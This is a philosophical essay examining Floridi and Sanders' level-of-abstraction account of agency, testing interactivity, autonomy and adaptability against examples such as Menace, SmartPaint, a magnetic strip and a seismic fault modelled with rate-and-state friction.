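# Whether a system described by its inputs and outputs can be told apart from an earthquake

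## How a person and an earthquake come to be described alike

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts. The standard example is an adult human being. But things without minds also change their surroundings. Acid eats through metal, and floods carry off bridges. The sentence "the earthquake destroyed the town" has the same grammar as "the arsonist destroyed the barn", yet most people would say that only the arsonist acted. It is hard to state what the arsonist has that the earthquake lacks, and philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have given quite different answers.

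In the much-cited paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders wanted to decide whether software can be a moral agent without first deciding whether it has a mind. They therefore needed an account of agency that doesn't mention free will, feelings or other mental states. Such a sparse account risks counting anything that has effects as an agent, including an earthquake.

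In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) asks what makes a human being called Alice an agent, leaving morality aside for the moment. His first answer is that she is a system, situated in an environment, that transforms that environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power on it. A system is whatever someone is describing, such as a person, a machine, a company or a crack in the earth's crust. A patient is the reverse of an agent, a system that something else acts on or that only responds, at least initially. Floridi calls this way of describing Alice LoA1, where "LoA" stands for level of abstraction. He writes, "At LoA1, there is no difference between Alice and an earthquake," and adds that there should not be one.

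He then moves quickly. Earthquakes can hardly count as agents, so LoA1 must leave out too much. Something has to go back into the description, and he proposes three properties: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. LoA1 with those three added is LoA2. (The labels are not stable across the literature. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to the 2004 paper, LoA1 is the user's view of a program and LoA2 the designer's.)

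The remark about Alice follows from choosing to write down very little, and the method behind it shows why. It is not a discovery about people, although it can sound like one.

### Observables, levels and models

Attempts to define "agent" by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions have a poor record. Floridi attributes this to unstated levels of description rather than to the lists or the word itself. People who disagree about what counts as an agent are often describing things at different levels without saying so, and he proposes fixing the level before asking the question. He takes this approach from Alan Turing, who in 1950 specified a setting instead of defining intelligence. The setting was a conversation through a computer interface, with response times taken into account, and Turing asked what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent there. A different setting makes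 for a different test. The Loebner competition, a later version with its own question format and scoring, accommodates chatbots that had no chance under Turing's original conditions.

A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system the variable stands for. For example, "the speed of the vehicle in that garage, from 0 to 150 miles per hour" is an observable, but "speed" alone is not. Applying a level to a system produces a model of it. People can describe one system at many levels, so one system can have many models.

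The stock illustration is an overheard conversation. Anne, a collector who may want to buy, says the object has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had a single owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says the engine is not the original one, the body has fresh paint and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. An eavesdropper would guess that they are discussing a car, though a motorcycle or an aeroplane would also fit. Anne's level has observables for security, storage and ownership history. Ben's has observables for the condition of the engine, exterior and interior, and Carole's for running cost, market value and maintenance cost. All three may be right, but nobody could work out from Anne's observables whether the engine is original, however carefully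 she had looked.

Suppose another buyer, Delia, joins them, and her level contains all of Anne's observables and all of Ben's. Delia's level is lower, or more concrete, than Anne's. Anne's is higher, or more abstract, because it contains fewer observables. Anne's level and Carole's have no observable in common, so neither is higher than the other.

Two systems, such as a person and an earthquake, are alike at level L if every observable in L has the same value for both. If a lower level M contains all the observables of L and some more, systems that are alike at M must also be alike at L. But systems that are alike at L may differ in the extra observables. Moving up from M to L can therefore make different systems alike, but it can't separate systems that were already alike.

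LoA1 has, in effect, one yes-or-no observable, which is whether the system changes its environment. The value is yes for both Alice and the earthquake, so they cannot differ at LoA1. This is why Floridi says that there *should* be no difference. Anyone who claimed to see one would be relying on information that LoA1 does not contain, such as the knowledge that Alice has plans.

### States, transitions and where an input begins

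Agency involves change, so the method must describe more than the values of the observables at one moment. Those values together are the system's state, and when one of them changes, the system passes to another state. The method therefore describes the system as a transition system, which consists of a non-empty set *S* of states and a family of transitions. Each transition is a relation on *S*, that is, a set of pairs (*s*, *s′*), where each pair means that the system can go from *s* to *s′*. Unlike a function, a relation allows a state to have several successors. The method needs this because a level usually omits some of the facts that decide what happens next, so the same recorded state can lead to different successors on different occasions.

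A transition is external, and represents an interaction, if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it. Otherwise it is internal. Putting Anne's vehicle away is external because it takes a driver as input and gives off a certain amount of energy as output. It ends with the vehicle in the garage, the engine off, the anti-theft device on and the ownership history unchanged. The description at this level doesn't specify whether the vehicle is then in use. It may be empty, or the driver may still be sitting in it, listening to the radio.

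Input and output are observables like any others, so whether a description includes them depends on its level. At a level that includes speed but omits time, petrol consumption and the position of the accelerator pedal, a car that reaches 60 miles per hour passes from one speed to another with no input or output, and the transition is internal. If the level also includes the pedal's position, the same change in the same car is a response to the driver's foot.

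Whether a system counts as interactive also depends on the length of the record. Floridi considers a rock in front of a video camera. Thirty seconds of film show no exchange between the rock and its surroundings, but on a record long enough to show erosion, the rock would count as interactive. Although the rock reflects light throughout, this does not count as interaction at the level of the film, because such an observation belongs to a much finer level.

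All this affects LoA1 because Floridi uses the verb "initiates" in the formal version of his definition. Whether a change starts with a system depends on how much of what came before the level includes. An observer who records only the shaking of the ground would see the slip of rock in an earthquake as a beginning, but one who also records the strain built up by the slow movement of tectonic plates would see it as a response. Similarly, Alice's running out of the house begins with her if the level omits the telephone call she has just taken, but is a reaction if the level includes it. Initiation is therefore a poor way to distinguish Alice from an earthquake, since both initiate changes at a high enough level and arguably neither does at a low enough one.

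The definition does not depend much on that verb, because producing an effect is enough to satisfy it. LoA1 picks out a role that almost any system can play at some point. For example, a vehicle is a patient when the driver parks it and an agent when it rolls backwards over a bicycle.

The comparison is also uneven, because Alice is a thing that lasts for decades and an earthquake is an event that lasts seconds or minutes. It would be fairer to compare the earthquake to one of her sneezes. The geological counterpart to Alice is the fault, the fracture in rock whose sudden slip is the earthquake. A fault has states before and after it slips, takes in strain and produces shaking, and can slip again. An account of agency that excludes earthquakes only because they are too brief to have a history would not exclude faults, so accounts of agency should be tested on faults.

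### "Agents" or "moral agents"

Floridi writes that earthquakes can hardly count as "agents", and the omission of "moral" matters. Read strictly, the sentence is hard to reconcile with the definition just before it. At LoA1 an agent is whatever changes its environment, and an earthquake does that, so it is an agent at LoA1. When Floridi then writes that it can hardly be one, he is using the word in another sense, at a level he doesn't name, although the method is supposed to eliminate unnamed levels.

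Replacing it with "moral agents" would remove the tension. An earthquake could still be an agent in the thin sense in which bleach is a cleaning agent, and LoA1 would suit that sense and be too high only for ethics. Calling an earthquake an agent in the thin sense is not odd. In *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders report the standard view that moral evil, such as war and torture, is the product of human agency, while natural evil, such as earthquakes and floods, is the product of nonhuman agency.

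The purpose of the three added properties depends on whether LoA1 fails to capture *moral* agency or agency as such. In the first case, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability belong to a theory of morality, and it is a direct objection to them that they have little to do with praise and blame. In the second, they belong to a theory of agency, and a separate test determines which agents are moral agents. The second reading fits better with the rest of the works. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* presents the three properties as guidelines for "agenthood", and in the book Floridi asks what makes an agent a *moral* agent only after introducing LoA2.

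Floridi's test for moral agency at that point is very permissive. An agent is moral if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil, and he defines good and evil as lowering or raising "metaphysical entropy", which is roughly the loss of being. An earthquake that ruins a town surely causes such a loss. If earthquakes were agents, they would come close to being moral agents, so almost the only thing that excludes them is the prior claim that they are not agents. That claim depends heavily on three properties that Floridi introduced to deal with one awkward example.

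It is fair to ask what entitles him to the example. He gives no argument in the passage for the premise that earthquakes are not agents. In the preface to the same book he complains that ethics relies on "often ungrounded, idiosyncratic intuitions", and he lists truths that people accept although they run against intuition, among them that whales are not fish. A stubborn reader could add "earthquakes are agents" to the list. Floridi's best reply is a qualification in the sentence itself: LoA1 is too high "for our purposes". People always choose a level for a reason, he writes a few pages later, and it is the reason that needs justifying. Someone who wants to know which things can be sources of right and wrong conduct has no use for a level that puts Alice and earthquakes together, whatever the true meaning of "agent" may be. (Whether this leaves the choice of level arbitrary is a dispute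 of its own.)

That reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes excluding earthquakes a condition the account had to meet from the outset. Meeting that condition is only weak evidence that the account is correct, because a great many properties would exclude earthquakes. The direction of the search also matters. Floridi starts with a description that contains too little and adds to it, a strategy he calls minimalist. Someone who started with a full description of a human being, and removed properties until what remained no longer seemed to be an agent, might well keep more properties than he does.

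### Three questions and the rival answers

The question of whether anyone can tell a person from an earthquake by their inputs and outputs combines three questions that do not have the same answer.

Can LoA1 draw the line? It cannot, by construction, and no fact about people or earthquakes could change that.

Whether a richer description in terms of inputs, outputs and states can distinguish a person from an earthquake depends on what a state may include. An observable can be any variable with a range of values and a stated meaning, so the formal definition allows an observer to add "intends harm: yes or no". With that variable, the description trivially distinguishes the two. The question is only interesting if the observer must work from what is visible from outside, without assuming anything about minds. This stricter form suits *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, whose point was to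 leave the question of minds aside.

Even under that restriction, an observer can tell Alice from an earthquake without finding what separates agents from everything else. If the observer records the energy released, a large earthquake differs from Alice by many orders of magnitude. But by that measure the observer would also group a quarry blast with the earthquake and a falling book with Alice.

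The remaining question is which property distinguishes a person from an earthquake. A good answer has to classify the other clear cases correctly too, and it should explain why the difference matters. If an account proposes several properties together, it also helps to check which of them a geological fault lacks, because only those can distinguish the fault from a person.

Definitions of an agent differ considerably in what an observer should look for. Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that exchanges influences with its environment, can change state without being prompted, and can have its rules for changing state altered by what happens to it. Others look for a goal, so that an agent is a system that steers towards some outcome and compensates for disturbances. A third definition starts from the observer and counts as an agent anything that people predict best by attributing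 beliefs and desires to it. Under an interventional definition, a system is an agent if its policy, the rule that links its inputs to its outputs, would have been different had someone changed the consequences of its behaviour. A geological fault is not an agent by this test, because its rule would have stayed the same. Some theorists of life hold that an agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, so that things can go well or badly for it. On the oldest view, an agent acts on intentions, for its own reasons, and a record of inputs and outputs is at most evidence of agency.

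## The answer from interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders do not derive interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from anything more basic. Floridi presents them as agreeing with earlier literature on artificial morality, and writes that the right level is "probably" one that includes them. The case for them therefore has to rest on how well they separate agents from non-agents. His examples include a rock, a pendulum, a set of matchboxes and a coat of paint. He sorts these less consistently than it seems, and the inconsistencies help to show which missing property rules something out as an agent.

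### What each property requires

A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. This requires external transitions and excludes anything that only acts or is only acted on. Aristotle's God is therefore not interactive, since Floridi describes him as affecting the world without being affected by it. This God satisfies LoA1, as an earthquake does, but fails at LoA2. Floridi's illustrations are looser than his definition. One is "the input or output of a value", though the definition requires both. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes interactivity as "response to stimulus by change of state", which omits the system's effect on its surroundings. Elsewhere Floridi gives the gravitational force between two bodies as an example, which would make everything with mass interactive at a level that includes that force.

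A system is autonomous if it can change state without the change being a direct response to an interaction. It must therefore have at least one internal transition between two different states. This is a much weaker property than autonomy in ethics, which usually means governing oneself by principles one has thought about. Even a swinging pendulum has it. Floridi's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He writes that its programmers could not explain its play in chess terms, because it had "learnt" from a large volume of games. The example is odd, since learning from games is a case of adaptability.

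A system is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Let *R* stand for the system's transitions at a given level, with their odds where a state has several possible successors. While *R* stays fixed, the system may pass through many states, but it will respond to the same situation in the same way each time, or at least with the same odds. If an interaction replaces *R* with *R′*, the system will respond differently to a familiar situation. An observer can test for this by comparing what follows on two occasions with the same recorded state and input, or, where chance plays a part, by comparing frequencies over many such occasions. An email filter has adapted if it used to let a certain kind of message through but stops it after its user has deleted twenty. A boulder that rolls down one slope and then another has changed state a good deal, but the rule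 governing those changes has stayed the same.

By this definition, a system is adaptable only if its interactions change its rules, so a system that does not interact cannot be adaptable. Floridi does not draw this conclusion, which rules out two of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no properties.

LoA2 records the degree to which a system shows each property. Floridi imagines a hospital security camera that records these properties in two systems, H and W. Both register a patient's condition, change the room's temperature without waiting for a stimulus, and revise their procedures based on which treatments worked or failed. One is human and the other is artificial, but nobody can tell which is which at LoA2. Floridi intends this result, which he needs for his later argument about moral agency. LoA2 has to distinguish Alice from an earthquake but not from a capable enough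 machine. He sets no minimum degree for any of the properties, so presumably any amount of each is enough.

### Thirty seconds of video

To show what each property contributes, Floridi looks for an example of every combination. He judges them all at one level, using only what an ordinary video camera records in about thirty seconds. This omits touch, long-term effects and "what we know already about the potential agents in question".

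| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Postbox, mill | Yes | No | No |
| Solar system, closed system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| (none) | No | No | Yes |
| Rock | No | No | No |

Floridi does not explain most of the entries, but the reasons are easy to guess. The juggernaut, the huge vehicle that carries a statue of the Hindu god Vishnu in an annual procession, is interactive because it and the crowd affect each other, and autonomous because it keeps rolling by itself. It is not adaptable, because running people over one year does not change its course the next. The postbox is not autonomous, because it does nothing until somebody posts a letter.

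Only Alice has all three properties. The rock and the solar system, the clearest cases of inanimate nature in the table, both fail on interactivity. In a film long enough to show erosion, the rock would count as interactive but would still lack the other two properties. The solar system is a harder case because it already has those two, so it would count as an agent at a level that recorded some exchange between it and the rest of the galaxy. Such exchanges do occur, since sunlight leaves the solar system and the gravity of passing stars disturbs the comets at its outer edge.

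The best solution is to withdraw the solar system's "yes" for adaptability, which the definition supports. At the level of the table, the solar system has no interactions, so no interaction can have changed its rules. Its row should therefore have no example, like the other row that combines adaptability with a lack of interactivity, for which Floridi admits that an example is difficult to conceive. He defines interaction as something that happens between a system and its environment, though he may have been thinking here of interactions among a system's own parts, such as planets pulling on one another or species in a sealed ecosystem adapting to one another. If interactions between parts were enough, many lifeless things could count as adaptable.

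Thirty seconds of film is also too short to support some of these verdicts. In that time the earth covers about 900 kilometres of an orbit of some 940 million, so the film could not show whether the rules of planetary motion had changed. It would not usually show Alice learning anything either. She might burn her hand on a pan and then reach for a cloth, but she would more probably be asleep, and look much like the rock, or be walking through a crowd, and look like a juggernaut. Alice gets three yeses because everybody knows that people learn, which is knowledge the level is supposed to leave out. Floridi's definitions say what a system "can" do, so they allow for abilities it is not using. But someone who has only the film has no grounds for crediting Alice with unused abilities while denying them to the pendulum. The table explains the three words well enough, but it is poor evidence that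 an observer could pick Alice out by looking for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi's main example, Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), gives the observer much more information. Menace is a system of matchboxes and beads that learns noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, by playing many games. The British computer scientist Donald Michie described it in 1961.

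Menace plays O and moves first. It has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions from which it may have to play, counting rotations and reflections of a position as the same position. Each box contains beads, with a different colour for each legal play. An operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and makes the play its colour stands for. The opponent answers with an X, and the operator goes to the box for the new position.

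After the game, the operator adjusts the boxes used for Menace's moves, at most five. If Menace lost, the operator leaves out the bead taken from each box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box and adds one more of the same colour. After a win, the operator returns it and adds three more.

The box for the empty board shows how this works. Symmetry leaves only three different openings: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. Suppose that the box starts with four beads for each, and that the first four games go like this:

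| Game | Opening and result | Corner beads | Side beads | Centre beads | Chance of a centre opening next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 1 | Corner, lost | 3 | 4 | 4 | 36% |
| 2 | Centre, won | 3 | 4 | 7 | 50% |
| 3 | Side, drawn | 3 | 5 | 7 | 47% |
| 4 | Centre, lost | 3 | 5 | 6 | 43% |

No bead stands for a strategy, and nobody has told the operator that the centre is a good place to start. The odds shift because successful plays leave more beads behind. A single win makes up for three losses, so one unlucky game does little lasting damage. Against a competent opponent, Menace's play generally improves. Floridi slightly overstates this when he writes that after enough games it becomes impossible for Menace to choose a losing play, because the operator will add beads for a bad play if the opponent fails to punish it.

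Floridi then describes Menace at three levels. At the first, the observer sees the board after each play of a single game, and the final result. Menace is interactive because it takes the opponent's plays as input and outputs its own. Floridi also counts it as autonomous. It is not adaptable, because one game offers no repeated situations to compare.

At the second level, the observer sees a whole tournament. About a third of the early games open in the centre. Suppose that twenty later games in a row all open there. If the chance were still one in three, this would happen in a given set of twenty games about once in 3.5 billion times. The observer can safely conclude that the rule has changed, and comparing the openings with the results of earlier games would suggest that playing those games changed it. At this level Menace is adaptable as well as interactive and autonomous, so it is an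 agent.

At the third level the observer can also see the contents of the boxes and the manual for working them. The rule that seemed to change now appears as a fixed rule to take a bead at random from the right box and, after the game, add or remove beads as the manual directs. Only the numbers of beads change, and they are part of Menace's state. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

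In the tournament description, the state includes the position on the board, *s*, but not the contents of the boxes, *b*, so the rule that the observer infers depends on something outside the state and can be written *R*(*b*). When a game changes *b* to *b′*, the observer sees the rule change from *R*(*b*) to *R*(*b′*). In the description with open boxes, the state is the pair (*s*, *b*), and a single rule takes each pair to the next. The same method works on any system whose changing rule depends on something that an observer could record, because including that thing in the state turns the change of rule into a change of state.

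Alice's learning could presumably be described as an update of her state too, if the description included the strength of every connection between her nerve cells and the laws by which experience changes those connections. Floridi anticipates a version of this problem. He writes that if an agent stopped being a moral agent whenever someone found a level at which its behaviour traced back to its designer, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents.

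Adaptability therefore becomes visible when we observe a system for longer, and disappears when we look at its internal workings. A physical feature such as a crack in a teacup doesn't disappear when we examine it more closely.

Two of Floridi's verdicts on Menace are hard to reconcile with his definitions. Autonomy requires internal transitions, which involve neither input nor output. But when the observer sees only the board, every play that Menace makes is an output, and all but the first are also responses to an X. Floridi points out that the choice of play looks undetermined at this level, but an unpredictable result can still depend on an input, as the result of a coin toss depends on somebody tossing the coin. Calling Menace autonomous is easier to defend when the observer can see inside the boxes, because taking out a bead changes the state of the box before anything reaches the board.

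The other difficulty concerns rules that an observer can see. When defining adaptability, Floridi remarks that if a system stores its rules in its internal state, and that state is visible at the chosen level, adaptability "may follow from the other two conditions". With its boxes open, Menace is interactive and autonomous and its rules are visible as beads, yet he concludes that it is not adaptable. He builds on this conclusion, so it should probably take precedence over the remark.

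He chooses between the levels according to what people can access. The buyer of a commercial program normally can't read its code, so a level that hides the code is appropriate for that buyer. Someone who uses open-source software can read all the code. The same program may therefore be an agent for its customers but not for its programmers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops this point by considering the table that controls an artificial agent. If the agent can't modify that table, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being that the user misses. On this view, the difference is enough to leave the designer fully responsible for what the program does.

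### SmartPaint and the hospital thermostat

SmartPaint looks like normal paint, but its electrical properties change when the structure underneath vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. Measuring these properties then shows that the structure needs maintenance. If the observer records only the electrical properties, they change for no visible reason, and Floridi counts the paint as autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records the vibrations, Floridi counts the paint as an agent. If the description also includes a model of how the paint works, the observer can see that the vibrations directly determine the electrical properties, so the paint is not an agent.

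The middle verdict, that a layer of paint is an agent, is surprising and seems wrong by his own definitions. He writes that the paint "adapts its state" on the basis of the data, but adaptability requires a change of *rules*, and the paint in his example could respond to its thousandth vibration exactly as it did to its first.

Floridi's treatment of a hospital thermostat supports the same conclusion. The device takes in the room's temperature and data about the patients' well-being, and controls a heater. He rates it as interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, although its inputs and outputs are just as visible as the paint's. He also explains how a system can lose its autonomy. If an observer records only the thermostat's colour, and the colour changes because of something unrecorded, the thermostat is autonomous. If the observer adds that cause as an input, the thermostat becomes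 interactive and is no longer autonomous. By this reasoning, the paint should lose its autonomy once the vibrations are recorded. This matters because paint that responds to stress is much more like rock than a learning program is. If the paint's rating as autonomous stood, the three properties would admit much the kind of thing they are meant to exclude.

The passage on the hospital thermostat also conflicts with the table, which classes an ordinary thermostat as adaptable. Perhaps Floridi was thinking that someone can turn the dial to change the temperature at which the heating comes on. But a camera can see the dial, so its setting is part of the state, as the beads are when the boxes are open. The passage is a better guide than the table. Floridi would count a more advanced thermostat as an agent if it were autonomous and could regulate its own criteria, and in a footnote he cites a 2011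 newspaper review of the Nest, a learning thermostat already on the market. He says the same of email filters that learn their users' preferences and companies that revise their strategies. These cases are less problematic because each involves a change in how the system responds.

### The magnet on the kitchen wall

The same matchboxes can be an agent at one level and not at another, but Floridi writes that most entities can't be considered agents at any level. If everything were an agent at some level, he argues, people would have to take seriously the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall.

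His whole answer depends on this claim. If every object were interactive, autonomous and adaptable at some level, everything would be an agent at some level. The difference between Alice and an earthquake would then depend only on which description someone chose. Yet he treats the claim as obvious and supports it only with the absurdity of the magnetic strip.

The strip is a poor choice because it has all three properties at a level with four observables: the weight of the knife offered to it, whether it holds the knife, the heat of anything that touches it, and the colour of its steel. It is interactive, since knives and hot pans act on it and it acts on the knives. It is autonomous by the same reasoning as for the thermostat's colour, since its steel dulls over the years and nothing among the observables prompts the change. It is adaptable because an interaction can change how it responds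 to the same input. Enough heat permanently weakens a magnet, so after someone leaves a very hot pan against the strip, it might drop a cleaver that it has always held. The magnet's strength is not an observable, so this counts as a change of rule, just as it did for Menace with the boxes shut.

The same method works for objects other than magnets, such as a leather shoe that softens with wear. The description has to hide whatever stores the effects of the past and record at least one change whose cause is hidden.

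Floridi could fairly reply that nobody has any reason to describe a magnetic strip in this way. He calls some levels at which learning software is an agent "natural", and he holds that levels can be better or worse, for instance in how much they explain. A description that leaves out a magnet's strength explains very little about when it will drop a cleaver, but a description of Menace that leaves out the beads also explains very little about its openings. If poor explanation disqualifies the level at which the strip is an agent, it may also disqualify the level at which Menace is one. Floridi can defend the level for Menace on the grounds that a player has no access to the beads, but a cook can't see magnetism either. The claim is much more plausible if it is that most entities are not agents at any level *that anyone has good reason to use*, but then it is only as strong as the account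 of good reasons.

### A characterisation instead of a definition

A magnetic strip that satisfied all the conditions would be a serious counterexample to an ordinary definition of "agent", but Floridi says he is not offering such a definition. Some terms, such as the names of biochemical compounds, come with a level so widely accepted that nobody notices it, and a list of necessary and sufficient conditions works well for them. Other terms have no such level, and he thinks "agent" is one of them. He offers an "effective characterisation" of these terms, an analysis that holds only at a stated level.

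Floridi contrasts this with two common reactions to the failure of definitions. Optimists keep adjusting the conditions, hoping that time and cleverness will bring agreement. Others blame the vagueness of the thing itself and settle for examples. Floridi thinks both groups overlook a hidden parameter, and he takes mathematics as his model. For example, 5 is prime among the whole numbers. If we also allow numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1, then 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), so 5 is no longer prime. Whether a number is prime depends on the set of numbers in use, but the answer is exact once that set is fixed.

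An effective characterisation is therefore as strict as a definition once the level is fixed. In the table, a system that lacks even one of the three properties is not an agent. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* calls the three "guidelines", but Floridi applies them strictly. One advantage of the approach is that if two people disagree about whether Menace learns, and only one of them has looked in the boxes, they can see at once why they disagree. The drawback is that a defender can answer almost any counterexample by saying that it uses the wrong level. Mathematicians can discuss 5 without saying which set of numbers is the right one, but someone who wants to know whether an earthquake is an agent needs to be told which level is right.

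Recent writers on AI often adopt the three properties without the parameter. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists them as essential features of an agentic AI. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also adopts them, but notes that they leave out goal-directed behaviour and adds normativity as a fourth condition. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) draws on Floridi and Sanders for the more general idea that a system can be an agent through its effects without having humanlike mental states. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, base agency on the three properties, but interpret them so strictly that bacteria qualify and current AI systems do not. One of their reasons is that large language models,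 the programs behind chatbots, cannot learn from experience as it happens. The example of Menace suggests that this depends on what the description includes. Suppose a user corrects a chatbot, and it answers the same question differently for the rest of the conversation. An observer who records only the latest question and answer will see a changed rule, while one who records the whole transcript as input will see a fixed rule applied to a longer text. Formosa and colleagues' verdict fits the second description much better than the first.

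## Whether a seismic fault meets the three criteria

Floridi introduced interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to exclude earthquakes, but he gives verdicts only on other things, such as a rock, a pendulum and a coat of paint. The nearest published attempt seems to be *Defining Agency* (2022), a personal blog post that applies similar criteria to hurricanes and concludes "Perhaps, but". Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet the three criteria, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to organisms. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a geological fault, so the application below rests only on the wording of the criteria and the physics of faults.

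### What remains when the shaking stops

An earthquake fails the test of adaptability because it ends before anything can happen to it twice. This has little to do with agency, since one of Alice's decisions would fail for the same reason. Events don't have rules that experience could change, but the things in which they happen may, so the system to test is the seismic fault.

Treating a fault as a system requires deciding where the fault ends. Thomas and Bhat (2023), in *Friction Laws and Numerical Modeling of the Seismic Cycle*, describe a main surface, where most of the slip occurs, inside a wider zone of fractured rock. The rock beyond that zone bends elastically for decades or centuries as the tectonic plates move, and springs back when the fault slips. If the system were the surface alone, the bent rock would be part of its environment and would push on it constantly. The system considered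 here includes the bent rock, because without it nothing would drive an earthquake. Its environment is then the distant plates and anything else that shakes it or that it shakes.

### A block on a spring

The simplest model of a fault is a heavy block on a table, pulled slowly and steadily by a spring. The block and the table represent the two sides of the fault, the spring represents the elastic rock, and the pulling represents the motion of the plates. At first friction holds the block still and the spring stretches. Once the spring's force exceeds the friction, the block jerks forward, the spring relaxes, the block stops, and the cycle repeats. Seismologists call this stick-slip. Thomas and Bhat recount that in 1966 Brace and Byerlee squeezed pre-cut rock samples and found that the pieces slid past each other in jerks. The idea that friction governs earthquakes comes from that experiment.

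School physics gives a surface one value of friction at rest and a lower one in motion. A version of this, in which friction falls as the block slides, can produce one earthquake but not a second, because nothing in it restores the lost strength. Rate-and-state friction, which James Dieterich proposed in 1979 after experiments on blocks of granodiorite, adds the missing recovery. *Uncertainty Quantification in Friction Model for Earthquakes using Bayesian inference* (2021) describes it as the gold standard for modelling earthquake cycles on mature faults. Helmstetter and Shaw, in *Afterslip and aftershocks in the rate-and-state friction law*, use a form of it that consists of two equations, given here with slightly different letters:

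friction = *a*₀ + *a* ln(*V*/*V*₀) + *b* ln(*V*₀*θ*/*D*)

d*θ*/d*t* = 1 − *Vθ*/*D*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| friction | The stress dragging the two sides past each other, divided by the stress *σ* clamping them together |
| *V* | The speed at which the fault is slipping |
| *V*₀ | A reference speed, chosen for convenience |
| *a*₀ | Friction during steady slip at the reference speed |
| *θ* | The state of the contacts, in seconds: roughly, the average age of the points where the two sides touch |
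| *D* | The distance the fault must slip to replace those contacts with new ones |
| *a* | How strongly friction rises, at once, when slip speeds up |
| *b* | How strongly friction rises as the contacts age |
| *t* | Time |
| ln | The natural logarithm |

Rough surfaces touch only at scattered points, and these points grip harder the longer they stay pressed together. While the block barely moves, *Vθ*/*D* is close to zero, so *θ* grows by one second every second. Slip destroys old contacts and makes new ones, which brings *θ* down. At a steady speed the ageing and the renewal balance when *θ* = *D*/*V*. Putting that value into the first equation gives

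steady friction = *a*₀ + (*a* − *b*) ln(*V*/*V*₀).

If *b* is larger than *a*, friction falls as the block slips faster. But slip also relaxes the spring, so the block keeps accelerating only if friction falls faster than the spring's pull, which requires a fairly soft spring. Stick-slip therefore has two conditions, which Helmstetter and Shaw take from work by Andy Ruina: *b* > *a*, and a spring stiffness *k* below *σ*(*b* − *a*)/*D*. If either condition isn't met, the fault creeps.

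For example, if *a* is 0.010, *b* is 0.015, *D* is one centimetre and the clamping stress is 30 megapascals (MPa; 1 MPa is about ten times atmospheric pressure), the critical stiffness is 30 × (0.015 − 0.010)/0.01, or 15 MPa per metre of slip. The stiffness of a real fault is roughly the rigidity of the rock, about 30,000 MPa, divided by the length of the patch that slips. A patch 30 kilometres long has a stiffness of 1 MPa per metre, which is below the critical value, so it produces earthquakes. A patch shorter than about two kilometres would only creep.

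Suppose the plates move 3 centimetres a year and the fault slips at 1 metre a second during an earthquake. The slip speed is about a billion times the plate speed, and the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21, so steady friction falls by 0.005 × 21, or about 0.1. With a clamping stress of 30 MPa, the stress drops by about 3 MPa. At 1 MPa per metre, the fault has to slip 3 metres to shed this stress. The plates then restore it at 0.03 MPa a year, which takes about 100 years.

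These values are realistic, though they don't describe any particular fault. According to Thomas and Bhat, a magnitude 7 earthquake involves a few metres of slip, and plates load faults at millimetres to centimetres a year. The least reliable part of the calculation is the friction at high speed. Laboratory experiments suggest that it can fall much further than the standard law implies, to 0.2 or less, probably because of melting, hot fluids and similar effects.

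### A few centuries of waves

The obvious level for a seismologist to look for the three properties includes the seismic waves that reach the fault and the waves that leave it, each recorded as none, weak or strong. It must also include the motion of the fault (still, slow or fast), which surveyors can follow with markers on either side. Without this, the fault would have no recorded state apart from its inputs and outputs, and no change in it could be internal. The record runs for several centuries and leaves out the slow loading, the stress and the age of the contacts.

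Interactivity is the easiest of the three properties to establish. A fault can send out waves that bring down bridges, and it can slip when waves arrive from elsewhere. After a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Landers, California, in June 1992, small earthquakes became more frequent at sites across the western United States, some more than 1,000 kilometres away. The lasting change in stress is negligible at such distances, so seismologists attribute the increase to the passing waves. Many of the sites were volcanic or geothermal, and a fault in cold, dry rock might not have responded. But the criterion requires only that the system and its environment *can* act on each other, and some faults clearly meet it.

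Most large slips follow no unusual waves, so at this level they begin without any input. This does not establish autonomy, because a slip that sends out waves has an output and so, like Menace's plays, is not an internal transition. Slow slip events can avoid this problem, because the fault slips over hours or days, faster than ordinary creep but too slowly to send out detectable waves. Faint tremors usually accompany these events, but Thomas and Bhat note that this is not always so. When there is no tremor, the fault goes from still to slowly slipping and back to still with no recorded input or output, so it has changed state by an internal transition in the strict sense.

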